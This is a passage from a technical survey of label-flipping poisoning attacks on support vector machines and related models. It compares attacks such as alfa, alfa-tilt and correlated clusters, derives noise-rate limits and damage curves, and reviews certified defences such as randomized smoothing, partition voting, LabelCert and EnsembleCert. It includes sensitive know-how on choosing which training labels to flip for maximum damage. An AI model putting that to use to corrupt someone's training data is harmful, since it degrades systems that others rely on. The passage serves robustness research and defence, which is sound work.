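Flips chosen for a linear SVM did serious damage to both kinds of SVM. Flips chosen for an RBF SVM hardly hurt a linear one on Skin, and did far less damage to it than to the RBF SVM on the other two datasets. This is probably because an RBF boundary can bend around small pockets of false labels, while a straight one can't. Shifting a straight boundary takes consistent flips over a large region, and those shift a curved boundary too. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's kernel should therefore assume it is linear.

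On the Australian data, the label flips chosen to attack a linear SVM damaged the RBF SVM more than the flips chosen to attack the RBF SVM itself. The search against the RBF SVM must therefore have missed more damaging sets of flips.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack on decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and naive Bayes. The nearest-neighbour results are weak evidence about transfer because they lie between 69% and 75%, mostly at 70%, which is the score of a model that has memorised the poisoned labels. A later paper, *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021), continues this work with another gradient-based attack.

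### Comparison with simple rules

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared their four attacks with three simple rules, which flipped the labels of the points nearest the boundary, the points farthest from it, or points chosen at random. They began with two synthetic two-dimensional datasets, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic one. Each had 200 training points and 800 test points, and the attacks flipped 20 of the training labels. The random rule had some advantage because it used the best of ten draws.

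The designed attacks generally caused higher error, and their flips formed clearer patterns. The correlated clusters attack did the most damage when the kernel suited the data. It caused the rise in error from 2.5% to 21.75% mentioned earlier, with an RBF kernel on the parabolic data. Alfa-cr and alfa-tilt did more damage than alfa on the data with a straight boundary, but not on the parabolic data. A linear SVM already made so many errors on the parabolic data that the flips could add few more.

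The second set of experiments used 500 training points and 500 test points from each of five real datasets. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tuned C and the RBF width by cross-validation and averaged the results over five splits. With 20% of the labels flipped, the designed attacks came close to 50% error, which is no better than guessing when the classes are balanced. The simple rules hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall and came close to 50% error on two datasets with an RBF kernel. Alfa and alfa-tilt did about as well on two other datasets in far less time.

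Farthest-first, an exception among the simple rules, worked rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF ones. This is expected, since a flip's influence fades with distance only under an RBF kernel.

The 2012 experiments give a partly different picture. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured what share of the labels each method had to flip before an SVM reached 50% test error. Averaging their figures over all ten datasets, with 200 training points each, gives:

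| Method | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Farthest first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Alfa | 27.3% | 11.0% |

With a linear SVM, alfa needed fewer flips than farthest-first on five datasets, more on four, and the same number on one. With an RBF kernel, alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten, and farthest-first came second on all ten, needing far fewer than random flipping. The paper's claim that alfa needed fewer flips than the other methods with both kernels therefore overstates the linear results.

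The RBF figures call for some caution because Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set the penalty for margin violations to 1 for every dataset instead of tuning it, and some of their RBF SVMs were weak from the start. On one dataset with 100 training points, two or three random flips raised the error to 50%, so the clean classifier must have been close to guessing already. The tuned SVMs of 2015 are a better test of how distant flips affect a good RBF classifier.

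Setting the target at 50% error also favors alfa. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert criticize farthest-first for sometimes pushing the error above 50%, because a classifier that is usually wrong still carries information. But a defender would have to notice this and reverse the predictions to benefit. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible would prefer 60% error to 50%.

Bal and colleagues provide a newer comparison on the Moon dataset. They trained an ordinary RBF SVM on labels from several attacks, with a clean accuracy of 96.8%:

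| Attack | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from a linear boundary | 95.7% | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| Alfa | 94.6% | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Alfa-tilt | 93.9% | 88.6% | 72.2% |
| Greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues | 96.7% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

In this comparison, farthest-first did about as well as the designed attacks, even against an RBF kernel. Its straight boundary may have helped, since flips chosen for a linear model seem to transfer well. The greedy attack did worst despite its extensive retraining. The SVMs stopped training early, so the ranking may not hold for fully trained SVMs.

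All of this evidence comes from small training sets. Real systems often learn from far more than 500 examples, and an attack that works on 200 points may be too slow or too weak at that scale. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) adapted alfa to a larger problem, the Enron spam data, with an attacker who adds mislabelled emails instead of relabelling existing ones. At a budget of 3%, the attack raised test error by only 2%. The paper concludes that an attacker who controls only the labels has little power compared with one who also controls the features.

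The transfer results suggest that an attacker does not need the full knowledge of the model that the 2015 experiments assume, but in every experiment here the attacker still has the training data.

The experiments also assume that every label costs the same to flip, which favours attacks on distant points. Alfa could handle unequal costs with little change, because its linear program would then rank points by score divided by cost. Alfa-tilt would need a new ranking formula, and if reserve vectors cost enough to flip, it would lose most of its usual targets.

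### Closeness to the boundary as a guide

Closeness to the boundary alone is a weak guide to which labels to flip. In the 2012 experiments, nearest-first needed more flips than random choice on every dataset with 200 training points, and with most datasets it had to flip more than half of all the labels. The distant points kept their true labels and probably held the boundary roughly in place. Since the points closest to the boundary are nearly all support vectors, the result also suggests that support vectors are not the best labels to flip.

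Nearest-first only roughly approximates ranking by α. Alfa-tilt is a more direct test because it puts high-coefficient points last, and it still produced nearly 50% error on real data. The strongest result in the other direction comes from handwritten 1s and 7s, where the top-k rule did more damage than alfa-tilt at a 10% budget, so a good target evidently doesn't need a low coefficient either.

Distance from the boundary is a better guide for linear SVMs, but it fails on some RBF ones. The successful attacks also all choose flips that reinforce each other. Zhao and colleagues plotted the flips their attack chose on a two-dimensional dataset and saw two clusters, one in each class, made up mostly of extreme points. The flips were very similar for all five victim models. Alfa-tilt's random boundary is meant to produce the same pattern, alfa reaches it by dropping flips that the retrained SVM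 does not fit, and correlated clusters finds it by trial and error.

*Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* argues that an SVM's reliance on a small subset of its training points is itself a risk when an attacker can change labels. That can be true even if the clean model's support vectors are poor targets. If an attacker flips the label of a reserve vector, which has no weight in the clean SVM, and the retrained SVM doesn't move far enough to fit the false label, the point becomes a support vector with the maximum weight C. The attacker can therefore choose which points the poisoned SVM relies on.

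## How damage grows with the attacker's budget

Plotting robust accuracy against the flip budget shows how much accuracy each extra flipped label removes. The curve starts at the SVM's clean accuracy and falls at a rate that depends on the attack, the data and the SVM's settings. Learning theory also sets limits that apply to every learner.

### Limits that no learner can beat

Let η be the share of training examples that an adversary corrupts. The lower limit on test error is 2η for adversarial label noise, and η/(1−η) in a model where the adversary can change features as well as labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues quote both limits but wrongly give η/(1−η) as the one for stochastic label noise.

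*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies that model, in which each training example has a probability η of coming from an adversary who may choose both its features and its label. In the core of their proof, two candidate rules disagree about only one example, and the adversary submits that example with the wrong label at every opportunity. With 1,000 training examples and η = 10%, about 100 come from the adversary and 900 are genuine. If 100 of the genuine ones are copies of the disputed example, the learner sees it 100 times with each label, whichever rule is true. It therefore has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of 100/900, or 11.1%, which is η/(1−η).

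Random label noise is much milder. Kearns and Li note that for some classes of rules, learners can tolerate random flips at rates close to one half. The true label stays in the majority everywhere, so a learner with enough data can recover it.

The 2η limit comes from *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), in which the adversary sees the whole training sample before choosing which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that this noise is at least as hard for a learner as malicious noise at the same rate. The limit is still 2η if the adversary can change only labels. This label-only model, called nasty classification noise, matches a flip budget, with η = L/n.

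The same kind of case explains the factor of 2. If 200 of 1,000 training examples are copies of the disputed one, the adversary can split their labels evenly by flipping 100 of them. Each flip removes a correct label and adds a false one, so 100 flips are enough to hide the correct label of all 200. A wrong guess then causes a 20% error.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that these limits assume a learner that always gives the same answer for the same input. A learner that answers at random on the disputed example is wrong only half the time.

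| Noise model | Adversary's power | Limit, fixed answers | At η = 10% | At η = 10%, random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Supplies a random share η of the examples | η/(1−η) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty | Sees the sample, replaces a share η | 2η | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty classification | Sees the sample, flips a share η of the labels | 2η | 20% | 10% |

Blanc also shows that a learner with fixed answers can do about as well as one with random answers if no single example makes up a noticeable share of the data. For photographs or emails that rarely repeat, the relevant limit for label flips is therefore closer to η than to 2η.

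All these figures are worst cases over data distributions. The proofs construct a distribution on which the learner must fail, so an attacker may do far less damage on an ordinary dataset.

The limits don't cap an SVM's error either. They roughly cap the error of a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors, provided the true rule is among its candidates and it has enough data. The true rule disagrees with ηn labels in the poisoned training set, and the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that, so the two rules can differ on at most 2ηn training points. An SVM minimises the hinge loss instead, so an attacker can push its error above 2η.

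### Measured curves

Bal and colleagues measured the accuracy of undefended RBF SVMs at several budgets. The table gives their accuracy at the end of training on handwritten 1s and 7s and on the Moon dataset. The figures in parentheses are the percentage points of accuracy lost for each additional 1% of labels flipped since the previous measurement.

| Labels flipped | Digits, top-k rule | Moon, distant flips | Moon, alfa-tilt |
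|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 97.4% (0.36) | 95.7% (0.22) | 93.9% (0.58) |
| 10% | 92.0% (1.08) | 90.0% (1.14) | 88.6% (1.06) |
| 15% | – | 82.3% (1.54) | – |
| 20% | – | 77.1% (1.04) | – |
| 25% | 74.1% (1.19) | 71.7% (1.08) | 72.2% (1.09) |

On the digits, the loss per flip triples after the first 5%. It rises fivefold on Moon with distant flips and nearly doubles under alfa-tilt. After that, it stays close to 1 in most measurements.

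A model that reproduces the poisoned labels should have a loss of 1. If an attacker flips 25% of the labels and the model learns all of them, its error should be about 25% plus its clean error, or 25.8% for the digits and 28.2% for Moon. The measured errors were 25.9% for the digits and 28.3% for Moon with distant flips. At a 5% budget, the same calculation gives 5.8% and 8.2%, but the measured errors were only 2.6% and 4.3%. The SVMs seem to have learned only a minority of the false labels at 5% and nearly all of them at 25%. The totals alone can't prove this, since a model could fail to learn some flips and make extra errors around others.

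The faster losses can also start at a larger budget. Under the alfa-tilt attack, the SVM trained on digits lost 0.2 points for each 1% of labels flipped up to a 10% budget, then 1.7 points for each 1% between 10% and 25%.

Other attacks did more damage per flip. In Xiao, Biggio and colleagues' strongest result on synthetic data, an RBF SVM lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy for each 1% of labels flipped. On real data, their designed attacks raised the error to nearly 50% with 20% of labels flipped, above the 2η limit of 40%.

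### Why damage can start slowly

Flipped labels change a prediction only when they outweigh the correct labels around them. Suppose the training set consists of 100 groups of nine nearly identical points, and the kernel is so narrow that the groups don't affect each other. The SVM then predicts the majority label in each group, so an attacker needs five flips to change a group's prediction.

| Labels flipped | Error, random flips | Error, five flips per chosen group |
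|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 18% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 45% |

Random flips rarely form a majority until the budget is large, so their damage curve starts almost flat and then steepens. Five well-placed flips always turn nine points, so the attacker's curve is nearly a straight line, with a loss of 1.8 percentage points per 1% of labels flipped. A slow start is therefore not inevitable, and in the measured curves it may partly reflect attacks that spread their flips too thinly or flip every label in a region when just over half would be enough.

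With a linear kernel, all the training points help to hold a single boundary in place, and the damage can come in jumps. Take 25 copies of each point in the four-point example, so that 25 training points lie at each of −3, −1, 1 and 3. As before, C = 1 and the test points are spread evenly from −4 to 4. An attacker who flips labels only at 3 gets these results:

| Labels flipped at 3 | Boundary | Test error |
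|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 13 to 18 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 19 to 25 | none | 50% |

The cap on dual coefficients explains the first jump. Each flipped point has the maximum weight of 1 and pulls the boundary to the right. The correctly labelled points at 1 pull back, and their total weight has to rise by 2 for each flip. After 12 flips it is 24.5, just below the maximum of 25, so these points can't offset the thirteenth flip and the boundary moves.

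The second jump shows how an SVM can exceed the 2η limit. With 19 labels flipped, the original boundary at 0 misclassifies 19 points in the poisoned training set, while a classifier that always predicts −1 misclassifies 31. A learner that minimizes the number of errors would keep the original boundary. An SVM minimizes hinge loss, which is 4 for each of the 19 errors, or 76 in total, and 2 for each of the 31 errors, or 62 in total. The SVM therefore learns the classifier that always predicts −1 and gets half of the true labels wrong, which is above the 2η limit of 38%.

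### How C and the kernel width move the curve

The value of C can decide whether an isolated false label changes a prediction. Suppose five positive training points all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the attacker flips the label of one. Without a bias term, and for C between about 0.4 and 7.9, the SVM's score at the flipped point is

0.94 − 0.25C.

The score stays positive, and the prediction correct, until C reaches about 3.8. Above that, the SVM adopts the false label.

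The kernel width determines how similar the points are. If they all have similarity s, the critical value of C is

4s / ((1 − s)(1 + 4s)).

This value falls to 1.3 with a narrower kernel that lowers the similarity to 0.5, and rises to 15.8 with a wider kernel that raises the similarity to 0.95. Wide kernels therefore resist isolated label flips better. But they also spread the effect of a cluster of flips over a larger area, so they may do worse once the attacker can flip enough labels to form large clusters.

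Bal and colleagues' results on Moon with distant flips fit this pattern fairly well. A larger γ means a narrower kernel:

| Setting | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, C = 10 | 95.2% | 93.8% | 87.8% | 65.1% |
| γ = 1, C = 10 | 96.8% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| γ = 10, C = 100 | 96.4% | 93.7% | 87.4% | 69.3% |

The narrowest kernel lost the most accuracy over the first 5% of flips, 2.7 points against 1.1 for γ = 1. By 25%, the widest kernel had lost the most, 30.1 points against 25.1. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so the small differences at 5% could be chance.

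The last row changes C as well as γ, but C probably made no difference. As the section on dual coefficients showed, training on Moon stopped before any coefficient could exceed about 7.8, so neither value of C limited them. The contrast must come from the kernel width or from the step size, which Bal and colleagues tuned.

In these experiments, the length of training had much of the effect that C normally has. Longer training gives the coefficients more time to grow, so the SVM can more easily fit false labels. With 15% of the Moon labels flipped and γ = 1, accuracy peaked at 89.2% during training and then fell to 82.3%. With 10% of the digit labels flipped, it peaked at 96.4% and ended at 92.0%. A defender would need correctly labelled test data to find the peak and stop there.

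Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose C separately for each real dataset and kernel, with values from 0.0078 for one linear SVM to 64 for one RBF SVM. Since the data, kernel and C all change together, their results cannot isolate the effect of C.

### Class separation and training set size

Moving the boundary takes more flips when the gap between the classes is wider. In the 100-point example, the inner points lie at −1 and 1, and the boundary first moves at the thirteenth flip. It first moves at the twentieth if the inner points are at −2 and 2, and at the seventh if they are at −0.5 and 0.5. Points close to the boundary have little leverage over the slope of a linear classifier, so it takes more weight on them to offset a flipped point far from the boundary.

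Theoretical work has found a similar relationship for malicious noise. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* reports that earlier efficient algorithms for linear classifiers could reach a given error only if the noise rate was at most proportional to that error times the margin between the classes. Halving the margin therefore halves the noise these algorithms tolerate. The paper's own algorithm tolerates somewhat more noise and, unlike SVMs, does not minimise a convex loss.

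Good separation may also explain the flattest curve in Bal and colleagues' experiments. They trained an SVM on film-review features from a language model that they had already fine-tuned on the same dataset. Its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.4% with 10% of the labels flipped, to 88.9% with 25% and to 85.8% with 40%, an average loss of 0.13 points per 1% of labels flipped. Fine-tuning had probably moved positive and negative reviews far apart. The attack's gradient ranking may also have been a weak way to choose which labels to flip.

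Adding more data of the same kind raises the number of flips an attacker needs, but may hardly change the percentage. In the repeated four-point example, with all flips at 3, the boundary first moves at these budgets:

| Training points | Flips needed | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 12 | 2 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% |

The theoretical limits depend on the attacker's share η, not on the size of the training set, so extra data lowers them only if it dilutes that share. That depends on how the attacker gets access. Someone who controls ten accounts on a spam filter loses influence as other users join, but someone who keeps control of 5% of all accounts does not.

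New data can also help if it fills gaps between existing points, because an isolated flipped label then has more correct labels around it. Neither Bal and colleagues nor Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested this by varying the training set size on a single dataset.

### What counts as a few labels

The smallest budget Bal and colleagues tested is 5% of the training labels. That is 25 labels on the Moon dataset, but about 650 on the digit images if all 13,007 are in the training set. The 10% budget on film reviews is 2,000 labels. To flip 650 labels, an attacker may need many accounts or access to the labelling process.

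The average loss over the first 5% of labels flipped is a poor guide to the damage from smaller budgets. On the digits, the average was 0.36 points per 1% flipped, but the first 1% might have had no effect if the losses began only at 3% or 4%. In the 100-point example, the first 12 flips do nothing, even though the average over the first 13 is nearly 1 point per flip.

The smaller-budget results described earlier come from other kinds of attack. The attack in *Poisoned Acoustics* targeted a single rare class, and the attacker in the Enron spam experiment added mislabelled emails instead of relabelling existing ones. Changing a single prediction can take far fewer flips than lowering overall accuracy, and proofs of robustness count the flips that a single prediction can withstand.

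A comparison with random flips at the same budget is also needed to show how much of the damage comes from the choice of labels. Bal and colleagues did not include one, so their curves combine the effect of false labels with the effect of choosing them well. The 2012 and 2015 experiments, which included random flips, suggest that the choice of labels can account for almost all the damage on easy data and less of it on harder data.

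If some labels cost more to flip than others, both the curve and the best targets would change. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues leave this case to future work. In the 100-point example, if every flip costs one unit, an attacker with 20 units can flip 20 labels at 3 and cause an error of 50%. If a flip at 3 costs two units instead, the same budget covers only ten flips there, which have no effect. The attacker could still flip 20 labels at 1 for one unit each, which would move the boundary to 2 and cause an error of 25%.

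## How many flips a prediction can be proved to survive

The damage curves in the previous section come from particular attacks, and a better attack could do more damage. A model that withstands those attacks at a 5% budget therefore isn't necessarily safe at 5%. By contrast, a certificate proves that a single prediction will stay the same whichever labels an attacker flips, up to a stated number.

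The certified radius of a prediction is the largest number of label flips that cannot change it, whichever labels are flipped. If an attack finds 23 flips that change the prediction, the radius is at most 22. A certificate provides a lower limit, which equals the radius when the certificate is exact. When the certificate is conservative, the prediction might survive many more flips than the proof covers.

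The four-point example shows both limits if the SVM has no bias term, as in several of the methods below. With points at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and C = 1, the clean solution is w = 1. Flipping any single label lowers w to 1/3, which leaves every prediction unchanged, so the radius is at least 1. Flipping both outer labels gives w = −1/3 and reverses every prediction, so the radius is exactly 1. With a bias term, flipping the label at 3 made the SVM predict −1 everywhere, so its positive predictions have a radius of 0, and the certificate for the SVM without a bias term would be false for them.

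A certified prediction can be wrong. If a classifier always gives the same answer, no number of flips changes its predictions, but on two balanced classes it is right only half the time. Most papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test predictions that are both correct and certified at a given budget.

Certificates still work when the training labels are already poisoned. If the defender's training set contains 50 false labels and a prediction has a radius of 60 flips, the clean labels lie within that radius, so training on them would have given the same prediction.

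### Smoothing over random labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, built the first classifier with a guarantee that each prediction will survive a certain number of label flips. In principle, their method flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a model on the result, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. An attacker's flips have limited influence on the vote because the random noise might have flipped the same labels anyway.

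If a share p of the noisy models votes for the winning class, the prediction survives r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, this certifies 19 flips. With q = 0.1 and the same majority, it certifies none, and even a majority of 99.9999% certifies only three. More noise gives a better guarantee for the same majority, but it also makes the models worse and the majority smaller.

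The formula also shows why nobody can run this method by training noisy models. Certifying 100 flips with q = 0.1 requires the losing share of the vote to be below 10⁻¹⁵³, which no feasible number of training runs could establish. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least squares, where the score is a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such sums, then gives an upper limit on the losing share. The resulting certificate is deterministic but conservative. They report that a slower combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same majority.

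On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, certified accuracy stayed at 50% up to 175 flips. It remained above 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, up to 427 flips, or just under 1% of the labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked an undefended network trained on 1,800 images of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of test images, flipping 23 or fewer training labels changed the network's prediction, with the flips chosen separately for each test image. Their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at the same budget. They call their attacks rudimentary, so the undefended network may be even weaker than these results suggest.

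For two classes, least squares can also be certified without smoothing. Sorting the contributions gives the exact radius of the ordinary classifier, as it does for kernel ridge regression. Rosenfeld and colleagues' statement that their classifier cannot certify anything without noise applies only to the smoothing formula.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training labels into k separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. Each flip can then affect only one model. Their version for label flips has three steps:

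1. Sort the training examples by their features and deal them out to the k parts in order. Labels play no role, so an attacker cannot move an example to another part.
2. Learn useful features from all the training images without their labels. The attacker can't change the images, so every model can safely use these features.
3. Train each model on the labels in its own part, and predict the class with the most votes.

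Suppose class A wins with n_A votes, and class B, its closest rival, has n_B. Turning one model from A to B narrows the gap by two votes, so the prediction survives

⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋ flips,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to B and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 700 votes against 200 and t = 0, the certificate covers 250 flips.

The formula assumes that one flip is enough to turn any model to any class. It needs no knowledge of how the models work, so they can be deep networks. But it also sets a ceiling of k/2, which even a unanimous vote cannot exceed. Levine and Feizi measured the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%:

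| Dataset | Models | Labels per model | Clean accuracy | Median certified flips | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 90.3% | 124 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 | 500 |
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.6% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.9% | 645 | 1,500 |

With 50 or 250 models, the median is at or just below the ceiling, so the formula limits it. Adding models raises the ceiling, but each model then learns from fewer labels. On MNIST, individual models were right 80.8% of the time when trained on 50 labels and 57.7% when trained on 20.

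Levine and Feizi tested a specialised version of their method on handwritten 1s and 7s. It had 95.5% accuracy, and every correct prediction was certified to survive up to 5,952 flips, 46% of the 13,007 labels. That is far more than the 25% budget that badly damaged an ordinary SVM on the same digits. The method probably withstands more flips because the images form two clear groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to show which group is which digit.

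Voting works badly when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one citation graph with seven classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts left each model with about four labels. Even with 80 parts, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% without splitting. The paper's remedy is for each model to label further nodes itself and then train on those labels too. Because these extra labels depend only on the model's own part, a flip still affects only one vote and the formula still holds.

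### Solving the attacker's problem exactly

Smoothing and voting both replace the original model with one that is easier to certify. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents LabelCert, which certifies a kernel SVM as it is, though the SVM must have no bias term. LabelCert searches all permitted choices of labels for the one that pushes a test point's score furthest toward the wrong side. If the score still keeps its sign, no label changes within the budget can flip the prediction.

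The difficulty is that each choice of labels leads to a different trained SVM. LabelCert handles this by turning the two-level problem into a single one:

1. It replaces training with the conditions that every trained SVM must satisfy. These are the rules that sort points into reserve, margin and error vectors.
2. It adds yes-or-no variables for whether each label is positive, whether each coefficient is 0 and whether each coefficient is C.
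3. It replaces each product of a label and a coefficient with a new variable, z. Linear constraints force z to equal α when the label is +1 and −α when it is −1. Similar constraints handle the remaining products.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and everything else is linear. The conversion involves no approximation, so the certificate is exact for any kernel and any C. But the program has 3m yes-or-no variables for m training labels, and solving time can grow exponentially with m. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, LabelCert is practical for only a few hundred training points.

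Sabanayagam and colleagues mostly used far fewer labels. Their two-class experiments had 20 labelled nodes, so a 5% budget is a single flip. On a citation graph with six classes and 120 labels, a standard graph network had a clean accuracy of 66%, but its certified accuracy was 10.7% at one flip and zero at two. Because the certificate is exact, an attacker could change the prediction for most of the test nodes that the network classified correctly by flipping a single label chosen for that node.

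These results apply to neural networks because, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with the hinge loss gives the same predictions as an SVM with the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its parameters.

### Exact certificates for larger datasets

ScaLabelCert, the 2026 successor to LabelCert, avoids the integer program by using a C small enough to fix the coefficients, as described earlier. It then sorts the contributions to find each prediction's exact radius.

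On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, 2% of the training labels. Levine and Feizi's method certified nothing beyond 500 flips, but that is the most its formula allows with 1,000 voters. The comparison also covers only the largest flip counts, where few predictions are still certified, so it doesn't show that the single model is better at 100 or 300 flips.

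The same paper introduces EnsembleCert, which improves the certificates for voting by dropping the assumption that one flip can turn any model. It works out how many flips each model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would change the overall vote. Suppose five models vote 4 to 1 for class A, and the four models voting for A would take 10, 20, 30 and 40 flips to turn to B. An attacker has to turn two of them, which takes at least 30 flips, so the prediction survives 29, while the vote-gap formula certifies only one.

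With more classes, an attacker can also move votes from A to a third class, or from a third class to B. Trying every combination would take exponential time, but EnsembleCert only has to find the fewest flips that let some class overtake A. If another class ends up in front, the prediction has still changed. For each class, this search takes time proportional to the square of the number of models. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about five seconds with 50 models and just under two minutes with 500.

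Better certificates change the case for splitting the data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used EnsembleCert on voters trained by kernel regression with a strong penalty λ:

| Dataset | Penalty λ | Few models | Median certified flips | Many models | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

A strongly penalised model trained on thousands of labels can withstand many flips, and dividing the labels among hundreds of models loses that robustness. With a weak penalty, dividing the labels helps. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of models, because each model was fragile however many labels it had. For the small-C SVMs, the CIFAR-10 median barely changed with the number of models until the new certificates became no better than the vote-gap formula.

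The gain on CIFAR-10, about 27%, is relative to the same kind of model with more partitions. It doesn't beat the best earlier result, a median of 392 flips for Levine and Feizi's networks with 1,000 models. On MNIST, their networks had a median of 485 with 1,200 models, against 82 for kernel regression with the same number. Their median is also stricter because it covers all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only those the model classifies correctly. The choice of model can evidently matter more than the tightness of the certificate.

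However, a single model can be certified against more flips than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On the 1s and 7s, one kernel regression model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble, with 10 models, had a certified accuracy of zero.

### What the guarantees assume

ScaLabelCert's SVM certificates require a small C, which can reduce clean accuracy by an amount that depends on the kernel. With the MNIST kernel that Mohgaonkar and colleagues used, the condition allowed C values of around 100, so it was hardly a restriction. The condition excludes the tuned RBF SVMs in the attack experiments. For those models, LabelCert is the only exact method described here, and it would require removing the bias term and probably using fewer training points.

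For neural networks, the certificates are exact only at infinite width. The gap between a real network and the matching SVM shrinks as the network gets wider, but Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds leave out the constants needed to calculate it. These certificates therefore cannot guarantee a specific number of flips for a network of a given width. EnsembleCert can also use certificates for finite networks, which bound every possible training update. These are looser and slow to compute, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested them only on CIFAR-10 with a few partitions.

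Most of these proofs also treat settings such as C and λ as fixed, but defenders often use the training labels to choose them. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose C by cross-validation, and Rosenfeld and colleagues set their penalty partly from how badly the classifier fitted the labels. An attacker's flips could change these choices, which the certificates don't account for.

### One set of flips for the whole test set

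All the certificates so far treat each prediction separately, as if the attacker could choose a different set of flips for each test point. That is right for targeted attacks, but an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to choose one set for all test points.

Separate certificates still give a valid lower limit on accuracy. If 60% of test predictions are correct and certified at 100 flips, no set of 100 flips can push accuracy on that test set below 60%. But the limit can be far below the true worst-case accuracy. In the earlier example with 100 groups of nine nearly identical points, five flips in a group change its prediction, so every prediction has a radius of 4. At a budget of five, no prediction is certified, yet any five flips leave at least 99 of the 100 groups' predictions unchanged.

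LabelCert also has a collective version, which adds one yes-or-no variable per test point and finds the largest number of test predictions that a single set of flips can change. When an attacker could flip up to four of 20 labels on a two-class citation graph, certifying each prediction separately guaranteed none of them for any of the networks tested. The collective certificate showed that more than 40% of predictions would survive for the networks that Sabanayagam and colleagues compared.

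For a standard graph network, the share of predictions that survive the worst single set of flips was:

| Flips out of 20 | Citation graph | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

These are shares of predictions that stay unchanged, whether right or wrong, averaged over several runs with 50 test nodes each. The first two flips cause most of the drop, and the next four add little. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus in many of their experiments and say the cause is unclear. One possibility is that a few flips make the network put every node in the same class. Nodes it already placed there would keep their predictions until the attacker had enough flips to swap the two classes, much as flipping both outer labels does in the four-point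 example.

Collective certificates take far longer to compute. With only 20 labels, they took 4.2 hours on average for the citation graph, and up to three days in rare cases. For voting ensembles, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) mentions Hash Bagging, a method that aims to improve collective robustness. ScaLabelCert and EnsembleCert certify predictions only one at a time. Their CIFAR-10 results therefore give an upper limit on the accuracy that a single set of 1,000 flips could destroy, but the true worst case may be much milder.

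## Defences against flips of influential labels

Certificates cover few of the SVMs in the attack experiments, so a defender with an ordinary tuned SVM must rely on defences without guarantees. Researchers test these by poisoning a training set, applying the defence and measuring robust accuracy. Older defences either limit the weight of every label or look for labels that differ from those of nearby points. A newer one, FLORAL, trains the SVM against a simulated attacker.

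### Limiting the weight of every label

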